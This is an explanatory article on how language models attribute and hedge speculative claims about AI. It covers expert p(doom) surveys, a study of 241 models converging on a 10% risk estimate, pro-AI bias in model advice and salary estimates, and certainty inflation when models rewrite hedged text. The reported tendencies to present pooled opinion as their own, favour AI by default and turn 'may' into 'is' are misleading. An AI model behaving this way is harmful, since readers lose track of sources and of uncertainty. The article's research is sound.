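# Whether language models faithfully mark the source and certainty of speculative claims about AI

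## What it means to mark the source and certainty of a claim

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a request. Many people now ask them questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia, including questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The sources on that future are surveys, forecasts, essays, company statements and novels in which people record what they expect, fear or imagine, with varying confidence. Such claims are speculative, meaning that today's evidence does not settle whether they are true. When a language model repeats one, it can include who made the claim and the doubt they expressed, or leave out either or both.

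### The terms

Attribution means showing in the text whose claim it is or where it comes from, as in "According to the lab's chief executive, AI will outperform doctors by 2030." (The examples in this paragraph are invented.) A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "may" in "AI may outperform doctors by 2030." Hedges are one kind of epistemic marker, a word or phrase that shows how certain or uncertain the speaker is. "Certainly" in "AI will certainly outperform doctors by 2030" is also an epistemic marker. An evidential marker shows how the speaker knows something. In "Apparently the new model can debug its own code," the word "apparently" signals hearsay or inference. Evidential markers are optional in English, while Turkish and some other languages have a verb ending for them.

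Hedging words are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, cites experiments in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability for a more serious condition, deafness, than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. If that carries over to AI, "possible extinction" will sound likelier than "possible delays" even when the two are equally probable. Numbers look more precise, but speakers round them, and listeners usually take a figure like 50% as approximate.

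Attribution shows who made a claim, and hedging shows how certain the writer is of it. The sentence about the chief executive has a source but no hedge, because the writer can be sure that the executive made the prediction without knowing whether it will come true. Without the opening phrase, the prediction becomes the writer's own. Flattened attribution is the restatement of a claim as plain fact when the original had a named source or a stated doubt. Certainty distortion is a change in expressed certainty, from "may" to "will" or the reverse, during a rewrite that was meant to keep the meaning. Even careful attribution can leave out a claim's evidential status, which is the kind of support it has (measurement, survey answer, forecast, argument, guess or fiction). For example, the sentence doesn't show whether the chief executive based the prediction on a model of medical progress or improvised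 it.

### How encyclopedias, forecasts and fiction mark speculation

Wikipedia's guideline on citing sources distinguishes footnotes from in-text attribution, which names the source in the sentence itself. Editors are to use in-text attribution for quotations, close paraphrase, and statements of opinion or uncertain fact. In the guideline's example, adding "John Rawls argues that" to a sentence about fair decisions requiring a "veil of ignorance" presents the claim as one philosopher's position rather than established truth. A footnote would also identify Rawls, but footnote markers tend to get lost when someone copies the sentence elsewhere.

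Some attributions don't identify anyone. Wikipedia's editors use the term "weasel words" for phrases such as "many people think", which leave out who the people are and how many there are. The invented example "Many experts believe AI could end humanity" appears attributed and hedged, but gives a reader nothing to check. Wikipedia's neutrality rules require a published survey to support even "most people think".

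Precise attribution can still mislead readers about how widely a view is held. The citation guideline warns against setting Charles Darwin beside a John Smith who writes that humans arrived in pods from Mars, because naming one person on each side implies that their views have equal support. The equivalent for AI is to pair the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.01%, with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99%. Both attributions are correct, but the pair doesn't show where most researchers stand.

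Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not covers predictions in a section headed "Wikipedia is not a crystal ball". Editors may include forecasts and speculation from reliable experts or recognised bodies, but they may not add their own predictions or any that lack a source. Predictions can concern the distant future. The ultimate fate of the universe, for example, is an acceptable topic because good sources discuss it.

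A well-made forecast marks its uncertainty with a probability, a date, a definition of the event and any conditions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, provided science continued without major disruption. Other respondents were asked about the full automation of *occupations*, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two events sound nearly identical, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost seventy years. A summary that says "experts expect AI to do all human work by 2047" uses the task forecast and omits the much later one for occupations.

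Essays mark certainty more loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two famous passages on why advanced AI might be lethal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that human bodies contain useful atoms and writes that the outcome "could easily" be quick extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes much the same point without a hedge. He writes in the present tense, about an AI that did not exist, that it neither hates nor loves you and has other uses for your atoms. In the original, readers can tell that this is not a report of fact, because the author's name is on the cover and an argument surrounds the line. When the sentence is quoted without that context, it still reads as a statement of fact, but readers can no longer see whose claim it is or how he argued for it.

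Fiction goes furthest in leaving source and certainty unmarked within the sentence. A novelist can write "In 2041 the system locked out its engineers and took over the grid" (a constructed example) as confidently as a reporter, because the cover or the library shelf tells readers that the book is fiction. Wikipedia's editors restore the marking in the text by describing such events as part of a fictional work. Wikipedia's crystal-ball rule allows an article on weapons in *Star Trek* but not one on "Weapons to be used in World War III".

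In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that the technology industry produces fictions of its own about artificial general intelligence, a hoped-for system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Belsunces Gonçalves calls these "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that audiences do not recognise as fiction because they are presented with the authority of science. They are also nearly impossible to check now because they are set so far ahead. The label is contentious, since the paper is a theoretical work based on selected statements by the field's leading figures, and a forecast with a date, unlike a film, can eventually prove wrong. Still, a company may well present a guess about what its technology will do as if it were reporting a fact.

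### Pre-training and post-training

Language models learn from all of these kinds of text. In pre-training, developers have a model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The procedure is the same for a survey report and a novel. The two usually have no separate labels, so the model can learn the difference only from cues in the text itself, such as a title page or the word "argues".

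Post-training turns the pre-trained text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. This training shapes tone as well as content, so it can change how often the assistant hedges or names a source.

### A survey figure, shortened step by step

Wikipedia reports one result from the survey by Grace and colleagues in its coverage of p(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. Slightly condensed, the passage comes to this:

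In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%.

That wording is careful by most standards, but it omits that only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered this question. It also adds a second layer of uncertainty by saying "could lead to". Respondents gave a probability that AI advances would cause the outcome, which is different from the probability that they could.

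The shorter versions that follow are all constructed. Take out the year:

> In a survey, AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4% and a median of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years.

The reader can no longer tell how old the opinion is, or when the hundred years began. Age matters a good deal for some of these questions. Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one, the 50% date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Answers about extinction hardly moved, but nobody could know that from an undated sentence. Now take out who answered:

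> In a survey, people gave a mean probability of 14.4% and a median of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years.

"People" could be anyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what happened when the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question, without the time limit. Before the event their mean was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered the original. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, though the later date, a small change in wording and multiple-choice answer bands may have contributed. Next, the time limit:

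> Survey respondents gave a mean probability of 14.4% and a median of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

In this case the number itself would barely suffer, since 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it are close. The loss is in what a reader can do with it. A 14% risk spread over a century and a 14% risk in the next ten years call for different responses, and the sentence now fits both. Then the mean goes, and the survey with it:

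> There is a 14.4% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

This is the most damaging cut. The figure used to summarise a disagreement. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers scatter, was 22.2 percentage points, larger than the mean, and at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less while a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. A further group, whose question concerned humans failing to control advanced AI, gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. One survey could thus have supplied 5, 10, 14, 16 or 19 as "the" chance. Grace and colleagues also point to research by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Without the survey around it, 14.4% reads like a physical constant. One trim remains:

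> AI has a 14% chance of causing extinction.

The question respondents answered combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, so their answers don't show how much probability they gave to each. An estimate for extinction alone can be much lower. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of extinction.

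Human authors also make such cuts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists the estimate of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as 50%, without qualification. In a question session with the evaluation group METR in June 2024, Hinton had given two figures: above 50% as an independent impression, and 10 to 20% all things considered. A reader cannot tell which of these the 50% represents, if either.

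### Three standards of faithfulness

Whether an answer is faithful depends on whether it is compared with the source text, the model's own confidence, or the state of the evidence, including how far experts disagree.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a one-line summary of an essay whose author states, without hedging, that advanced AI will end humanity. "The author holds that advanced AI will end humanity" is faithful to the source. "The author worries that advanced AI might end humanity" is a certainty distortion, even though many researchers would consider the softer claim closer to the truth. "Researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI threatens humanity" fits the evidence but fails as a summary, because the essay's author didn't say that.

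Suppose the user instead asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers usually estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by sampling many answers to the same question and counting how often they contradict each other. If a model answers "no" eleven times out of twenty and "yes" nine times (invented numbers), a flat "No, it won't" hides that the model was almost as likely to answer "yes". Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses in words and its intrinsic confidence. A model that answers "no" all twenty times is faithfully calibrated when it says "No, it won't", but that answer is still badly out of line with expert opinion. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more.

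Plain calibration compares stated confidence with how often the answers turn out to be correct. Ulmer and colleagues explain that answers given at 45% confidence should be right about 45 times in 100. Measuring this requires known answers, which don't yet exist for claims about the coming century. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents know AI but have no special skill at forecasting, and only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. An answer that reports the 5% median can be faithful to what those researchers think and still be far from the true risk.

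## What models say about AI's dangers and prospects

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question that AI researchers had answered three years earlier in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The question sets no time limit and asks how likely the respondent thinks it is that advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk kept the wording, so the models' answers can be compared directly with the researchers'.

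### One question, 241 models

Kauk queried the models, which came from 33 developers, through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each call was a single message with no web access, so an answer could draw only on what the model had learned in training. The message asked for a best estimate of the probability, lower and upper bounds that the model was 90% confident contained it, the most likely primary cause out of four, and a justification of at most 150 words. The reply had to contain only JSON, a rigid format that software can read.

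Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Kauk queried every model at each reasoning setting it offered, five times per setting, and averaged the five answers. The exercise cost about $35 and yielded 3,210 usable answers from the 241 models. At their default settings, the models agreed far more closely than the researchers had:

| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 |
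|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' full range, including the 5% of answers at each end that the middle 90% leaves out, ran from 0% to 100%. Averaging explains a little of the contrast, since each model's figure is the mean of five answers and each researcher answered once. But a rough calculation from the run-to-run variation Kauk reports puts the standard deviation of the models' single answers at around 6 points, about a quarter of the researchers' 23.

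The models' 10% is twice the surveyed researchers' median and well below their mean, but it equals the median for the survey's separate question about losing control of advanced AI. It is also the low end of the ranges that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists for Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20%) and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (10 to 25%). A model trained on all of this could have arrived at 10% in several ways, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

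Newer models' estimates varied even less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among models released from 5 March 2026 onwards and 5.5 among those released earlier. They were no higher than older models' estimates, but more expensive models gave higher ones. In Kauk's statistical analysis, a typical model costing $0.03 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input gives an estimate of 7.0%, and one costing $16 gives 13.2%. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. If every model were repeating one memorised figure, the estimates shouldn't rise with price, so something else must shape them too. That could be insight, but expensive models may just have absorbed more of what people worried about AI have written.

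More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimate but widened the interval around it, mostly at the upper end. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 points lower when models answered without reasoning and 2.7 points higher when they reasoned as much as they could. By contrast, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* became more confident after about an hour of talk and discussion. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%, and the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The comparison is loose because the audience heard other people's arguments, while the models only extended their own text.

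The models chose "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI systems, as the cause in 88% of answers. Another 10% chose competition between companies or states, 1% chose accidents in organisations, and almost none chose deliberate misuse. The prompt allowed only one choice, so the answers don't show whether a model found loss of control slightly likelier than an arms race or ruled the arms race out. Kauk has no human answers for comparison. The researchers in the 2023 survey were hesitant about at least one part of the loss-of-control scenario. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median rating fell below an even chance.

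### How far the experts disagree

A wide spread of answers can reflect mixed feelings within individuals as well as disagreement between them. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that outperform humans at every task. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

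The numbers also change with the wording, and not always sensibly. The mean for loss of control was higher than the mean for AI advances of any kind, although loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome.

Other groups have given far lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite 2022 work by Karger and colleagues, in which superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. These estimates should be lower than answers to Kauk's question because they cover only extinction and have a deadline. But the two expert groups answered the same question as the superforecasters, and their estimates were roughly eight and twelve times higher.

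Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fall into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives for self-preservation and control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety vocabulary, which Field takes as a reason to explain the concepts better. However, being worried could equally lead people to read more about AI safety. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from one fellowship programme, so the survey's percentages are rough.

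In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into separate premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, and classed 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The speakers seldom disputed current facts, but they differed over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the state of today's technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

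Some of the people behind the best-known numbers have little confidence in them. Hinton told CNN, according to Axios, that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". A listener who hears "10 to 20%" together with that remark knows that the figure is a guess. A reader who gets a probability and an interval in a model's JSON reply can't tell this unless the explanation includes it.

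### Is the 10% a flattened attribution?

Kauk searched the models' explanations of their probability estimates for words such as "survey", "poll", "expert", "researcher" and "forecaster", and found at least one of them in 18% of the answers. Kauk doubts that the models reached an independent judgment. Their estimates plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training, and the models may therefore convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". If so, most of the answers present other people's pooled opinion as the model's own estimate and omit the disagreement behind it.

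The word count is an imprecise measure of attribution. It would include an explanation that warns "researchers may not solve alignment in time", which attributes nothing to anyone, and miss one that cites Hinton by name. A match also doesn't show that the explanation gives a survey as the source of the number. The 18% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and Kauk notes that models may have mentioned surveys in reasoning that the study didn't analyse.

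The comparison between 241 models and 1,321 people is a more serious problem. If each model reports its best summary of expert opinion, the models' answers will be similar however much the experts differ. Individual researchers' answers in the survey had a standard deviation of 23 points, but the means of repeated samples of 1,321 such researchers would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points (23 divided by the square root of 1,321). Models that each estimated the mean would agree almost perfectly without misrepresenting anyone, provided they made clear that they were giving a mean.

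If pooling explains the narrow spread, the missing attribution is harder to excuse, because a pooled figure depends on whose estimates went into it. It could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 50%, depending on whether the estimates came from superforecasters, AI researchers or the Harvard audience. A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell whose views it represents, if anyone's.

The format of the prompt is a better defence of the models. Kauk asked for "your best estimate" and a brief justification of "your judgment", but not for the source of the estimate. A model that answers with a number and some reasons has done what the user wanted, and the researchers in the original survey gave bare numbers too. With more room, a model sometimes names a source. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an exchange among six models on the website of an AI software company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro defended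 10% partly on the ground that it "aligns closely with expert surveys like AI Impacts". AI Impacts is the organisation behind the survey by Grace and colleagues. The attribution is loose, because only one of the survey's three questions had a median of 10%, and Gemini went on to argue about "literal extinction", which none of the questions covered separately.

The experts' views may also have changed. Their answers date from October 2023 and the models' from November 2026, and AI advanced enormously in between. A new survey might find researchers closer together, or closer to 10%. More recent evidence shows little sign of such a change. Field's two camps date from 2025, and LeCun and Yampolskiy were still at opposite extremes in the public views that Axios collected in September 2026. Neither source samples researchers at random, so they can't rule out a shift among researchers with less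 extreme views.

Kauk's results are strong evidence that models converge, but weaker evidence that they drop the source or doubt attached to a claim. Nobody has traced the 10% figure to an original claim that had either. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the figure persists. If it disappeared, the case that models had been repeating other people's numbers would be much stronger.

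### Agreement between models is not certainty

The interval that each model gave measures that model's own uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with the spread between models. For example, two models might both give a best estimate of 10%, one with an interval from 8% to 12% and the other with an interval from 1% to 45% (these intervals are invented). The second interval indicates great uncertainty, and the summary "both models put the risk at 10%" omits it.

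In Kauk's data, newer models' estimates clustered more tightly around 10%, but their upper bounds were higher than older models', while their lower bounds didn't differ. The estimates therefore agreed more across models even as each model's range showed more uncertainty. The shrinking spread alone would wrongly suggest that AI systems were becoming more certain about the risk.

Answers also vary in a third way, which a user who asks only once cannot see. When Kauk repeated the question to the same model at the same setting, the answer often changed. These repeats accounted for nearly half of the variation among single answers, and differences between models and settings accounted for the rest.

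Language models share much of their training text and many of their training methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among laboratories that repeat a measurement independently. If ten models answer 10%, that may be little more than one source consulted ten times. Even so, one reason Gemini gave for its vote in the Opper exchange was that 10% was the strongest consensus position among the models taking part.

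The models' agreement on 10% may also depend on the question. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* had five models choose from fixed bands for the probability that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It compared disempowerment to the position of pet cats today. Three models picked 26 to 50% and two picked 1 to 10%. Five answers are very weak evidence, and Opper's question assumes superintelligence while Kauk's doesn't. But Kauk used only one English prompt, and varying the question like this would show how consistently the models answer 10%.

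### AI as the default recommendation

Claims about AI's prospects are also speculative, and many come as advice. A model that recommends AI as the best long-term investment is making a forecast, even if the answer isn't phrased as one. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments, run between November 2025 and January 2026, that tested whether models favour AI when people ask for advice with no stated connection to it.

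The first test used 100 prompts on investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" Each of the four domains had five questions in five phrasings. No prompt mentioned AI or supplied options. Seventeen models answered, four proprietary (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) and thirteen with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The proprietary models included AI or machine learning in 88% of their lists, at an average rank of 1.22 when it appeared. The open-weight models included it in 75%, at an average rank of 1.79. The rates varied a lot by domain, with proprietary models including AI in every list of startup ideas and 99% of the lists about study, but in 70% of those about investment.

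Ranking AI highly isn't necessarily a mistake. During an AI boom, AI may well be among the five best things to study, and such lists have no correct answer to check against. Trabelsi and colleagues argue that including AI almost automatically looks more like a fixed default than a weighing of options, and that experts are more cautious about AI as an investment, with some calling it a bubble. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it.

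The salary experiment does have an answer key. The team took job records from applications for H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, and matched AI jobs with other jobs of the same occupation code, region, industry and full-time status. Fourteen models estimated the pay for 2,000 job titles each. For every title, the researchers computed the percentage error

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{predicted wage} - \text{actual wage}}{\text{actual wage}} \times 100$$

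and then subtracted the average error for the other jobs from the average error for AI jobs. Suppose two matched jobs both pay $100,000, and a model guesses $115,000 for the AI job and $105,000 for the other (invented figures). It has overestimated both, but the AI job by 10 points more. This subtraction is the strength of the design: a model that overestimates all salaries equally scores zero, and so does one that correctly reports higher pay for AI jobs.

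The extra overestimate averaged 10.3 points for the proprietary models and 4.2 for the open-weight ones. Among the proprietary models, it was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0 points) and smallest for Grok 4.1 Fast (4.9). Of the ten open-weight models, only Mixtral-8x7B showed no clear effect, and no model erred in the opposite direction.

In the third experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues examined how twelve open-weight models represent AI internally. A language model turns any phrase into a long list of numbers, and phrases that it treats as related tend to get similar lists. The researchers compared the lists for "Artificial Intelligence" and thirteen other fields with those for generic phrases such as "An academic discipline". AI's list was the most similar on average. It was also the most similar to those for both flattering phrases ("The leading academic discipline") and insulting ones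 ("The most disappointing academic discipline"). They therefore propose that AI is central among the models' concepts, and so comes up readily whatever the question, rather than that the models like AI.

This last result is the weakest of the three. The field nearest to AI was earth science, which few people would call a default answer. A bigger problem is that all five comparison fields with two-word names, such as computer science and civil engineering, came closer to AI's position than any of the eight with one-word names, such as physics and economics. The measure may partly reflect a resemblance between longer phrases.

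Trabelsi and colleagues later repeated the first two tests with eleven models, nine of them new to the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, but in only 41% of those about investment. The models overestimated AI salaries by 7.5 points more than other salaries. This time the prompt stated the year of the job, which addresses the concern that the models had been quoting more recent pay. The team also swapped the titles of matched jobs, changing nothing else. An AI title raised the salary estimate by about 10%, well above the real difference in pay between the matched jobs. The gap between proprietary and open-weight models mostly closed, with AI titles raising estimates by 9.5% in proprietary models and 10.5% in open-weight ones.

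### Alarm and enthusiasm together

In one study, models give AI a one in ten chance of destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, and in the other they recommend it as the thing to study, fund and build. These answers are consistent, since work on a technology can pay well even if the technology endangers everyone. In the 2023 survey, 64% of researchers likewise gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

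The results don't show a general bias for or against AI, however. In Kauk's study, the models' median estimate of the risk is higher than the researchers', but their mean estimate is lower. Kauk also found no difference between proprietary and open-weight models once price and other factors were held constant. If post-training at the big companies made models promote their own industry, one might expect the proprietary models to play down the risk. Models may treat AI as very important, for good and ill, because so much of the recent text they learned from does, which would fit both studies. The evidence for this explanation is limited. Kauk asked only about AI, so the study can't show whether the same models would give similar figures for other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

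In all of these studies, models gave similar answers to questions on which informed people disagree, and the formats left little room to mention the disagreement. Trabelsi and colleagues asked for lists of five and for salary figures alone. They didn't record whether the models hedged their recommendations or attributed them to anyone. Their findings concern which claims models favour and bear on attribution only indirectly. If a model recommends AI almost regardless of the question, readers have more reason to need to know whose forecast the advice is based on.

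### Answers in ordinary prose

Most people ask a model something like "Is AI going to wipe us out?" rather than requesting JSON, and they get several paragraphs in reply. That leaves room for the model to name a survey, describe the two camps or say that nobody knows. The obvious way to study these answers is to collect many of them and code every claim for its source and hedges. A limited search in December 2026 found no study that has done this for AI timelines or AI risk.

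Researchers have studied part of this question on other subjects. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when models answered questions with known answers, 75% of their wrong answers contained no unprompted hedges. When models tried to answer questions that lacked necessary context, they first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 attempts. Questions about AI risk often lack such context. For example, "What is the chance of doom?" specifies neither a date nor an outcome. But these figures may not apply to AI risk, because models might treat a famous open question with more care than an obscure factual one.

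Hedges alone wouldn't show that a model marks speculation faithfully. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written rules for their behaviour, includes two sample answers to a user who asks how advanced AI will become and whether it could control humans. The answer labelled bad is that AI will "inevitably" surpass humans in every domain and that control will be impossible. The answer labelled good is that advanced systems "will likely remain sophisticated tools" without agendas of their own. This second answer is calmer and includes a hedge, but it names no source and takes a side. In Field's survey of experts, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. A model that imitated the good answer would score well on a count of hedges while presenting one camp's forecast as its own.

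Kauk has published the raw replies, including more than three thousand short explanations of the 10%. The format limited what these explanations could include, but researchers could still code them by hand for sources and hedges without querying any model again.

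## What happens to hedged claims when models rewrite them

When a user pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for a plainer version, the model receives the source with its hedges. Researchers can then compare the two texts and count what changed, which they can't do when a model answers from memory. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for scientific findings and chest X-ray reports. One report mentioned chronic lung disease as a possible explanation, among others, for the extra space behind a patient's breastbone. In its paraphrase, the open-weight model Qwen3 8B attributed the space to the disease.

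### Measuring a change in certainty

Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change between a source sentence and its rewrite is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

If δ is positive, the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and if it is negative, less certain. Belem and colleagues define the rate of certainty distortion (CD) as the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It has an upward and a downward part:

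$$\text{CD} = \text{CD}_{\uparrow} + \text{CD}_{\downarrow}$$

Suppose a model rewrites ten sentences, making four more certain and two less certain, and leaving the certainty of the other four unchanged. The upward part of the measure is then 40%, the downward part 20% and the total 60%. The measure ignores the size of a change, so changing "suggests" to "shows" counts as much as changing "might" to "certainly will".

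$c(x)$ can't be observed directly. Earlier researchers trained small classifiers to score one text at a time, but the scores barely change when fairly confident wording becomes more confident. One classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead gave the original and the rewrite together to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without saying which was which. They asked it which text presented its main finding more confidently, and whether the difference was clear, slight or absent. Because models can favour a text for its position, the researchers submitted each pair in both orders. If the model picked a different text each time, they counted the pair as unchanged.

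The team tested an early version of this judge on sentences they had deliberately altered. It caught 99 of 100 reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 increases, but it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. The final version gives finer-grained answers and may do better, but some of the distortion it reports is probably still this kind of error.

Human readers find the task hard too. The team had 129 annotators compare 20 pairs each, from a set of 240. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers therefore compared each person's judgments with the average of everyone else's. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, individual annotators averaged 0.34 and the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 0.47, so the judge matched the average reader more closely than a typical annotator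 did. But readers often disagree about whether a sentence has become more certain, and no judge can settle those cases.

### How often rewriting changes certainty

The main test used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from X-ray reports, half of which the team picked because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. This is the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source:

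| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In the news versions, Claude and Gemini used stock phrases from science reporting. In one original sentence, some studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make a wound regenerate. Claude's version begins "Scientists have discovered", which shows that a rewrite can add a vague source while removing the doubt.

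Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, with ratios of 0.9 and 1.0. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty 3 times as often as it lowered it, the highest ratio of any model, while Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it (0.6).

A hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so some inflation is expected. To allow for this, the team compared the most hedged quarter of the findings with the most confident quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most hedged findings and lowered that of only 20 to 50% of the most confident ones. The figure for hedged findings is the more relevant one for speculative claims.

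Most of the changes were slight. Counting only the judge's "clearly" verdicts lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4–16%, although four of the five models still lean toward greater certainty. With one of the older classifiers, the rate is 29–42%. The headline figure of 75% is the share of rewrites with any detectable change, and far fewer would seriously mislead a reader.

Larger models did somewhat better at news rewriting in two of three families. The share of rewrites that changed certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. The full GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, was no better than the nano version, but it raised certainty in only 15.1% of its rewrites and lowered it in 31%. A bias towards certainty is therefore common but not universal among these models, all of which have since been replaced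 by newer ones.

Rates were lower for whole documents. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, but there were 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. In full X-ray findings, the rate was 2 to 5%. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they haven't yet checked the judge used for longer texts against human readers.

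Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found much heavier losses in medical text. They labelled 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents, using five levels that range from firm denial to a plan to test for something. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient. The models omitted many conditions. When they included one, they kept its original level in only 34 to 46% of cases, stated it as definite in 38 to 45%, and added doubt in about 2%.

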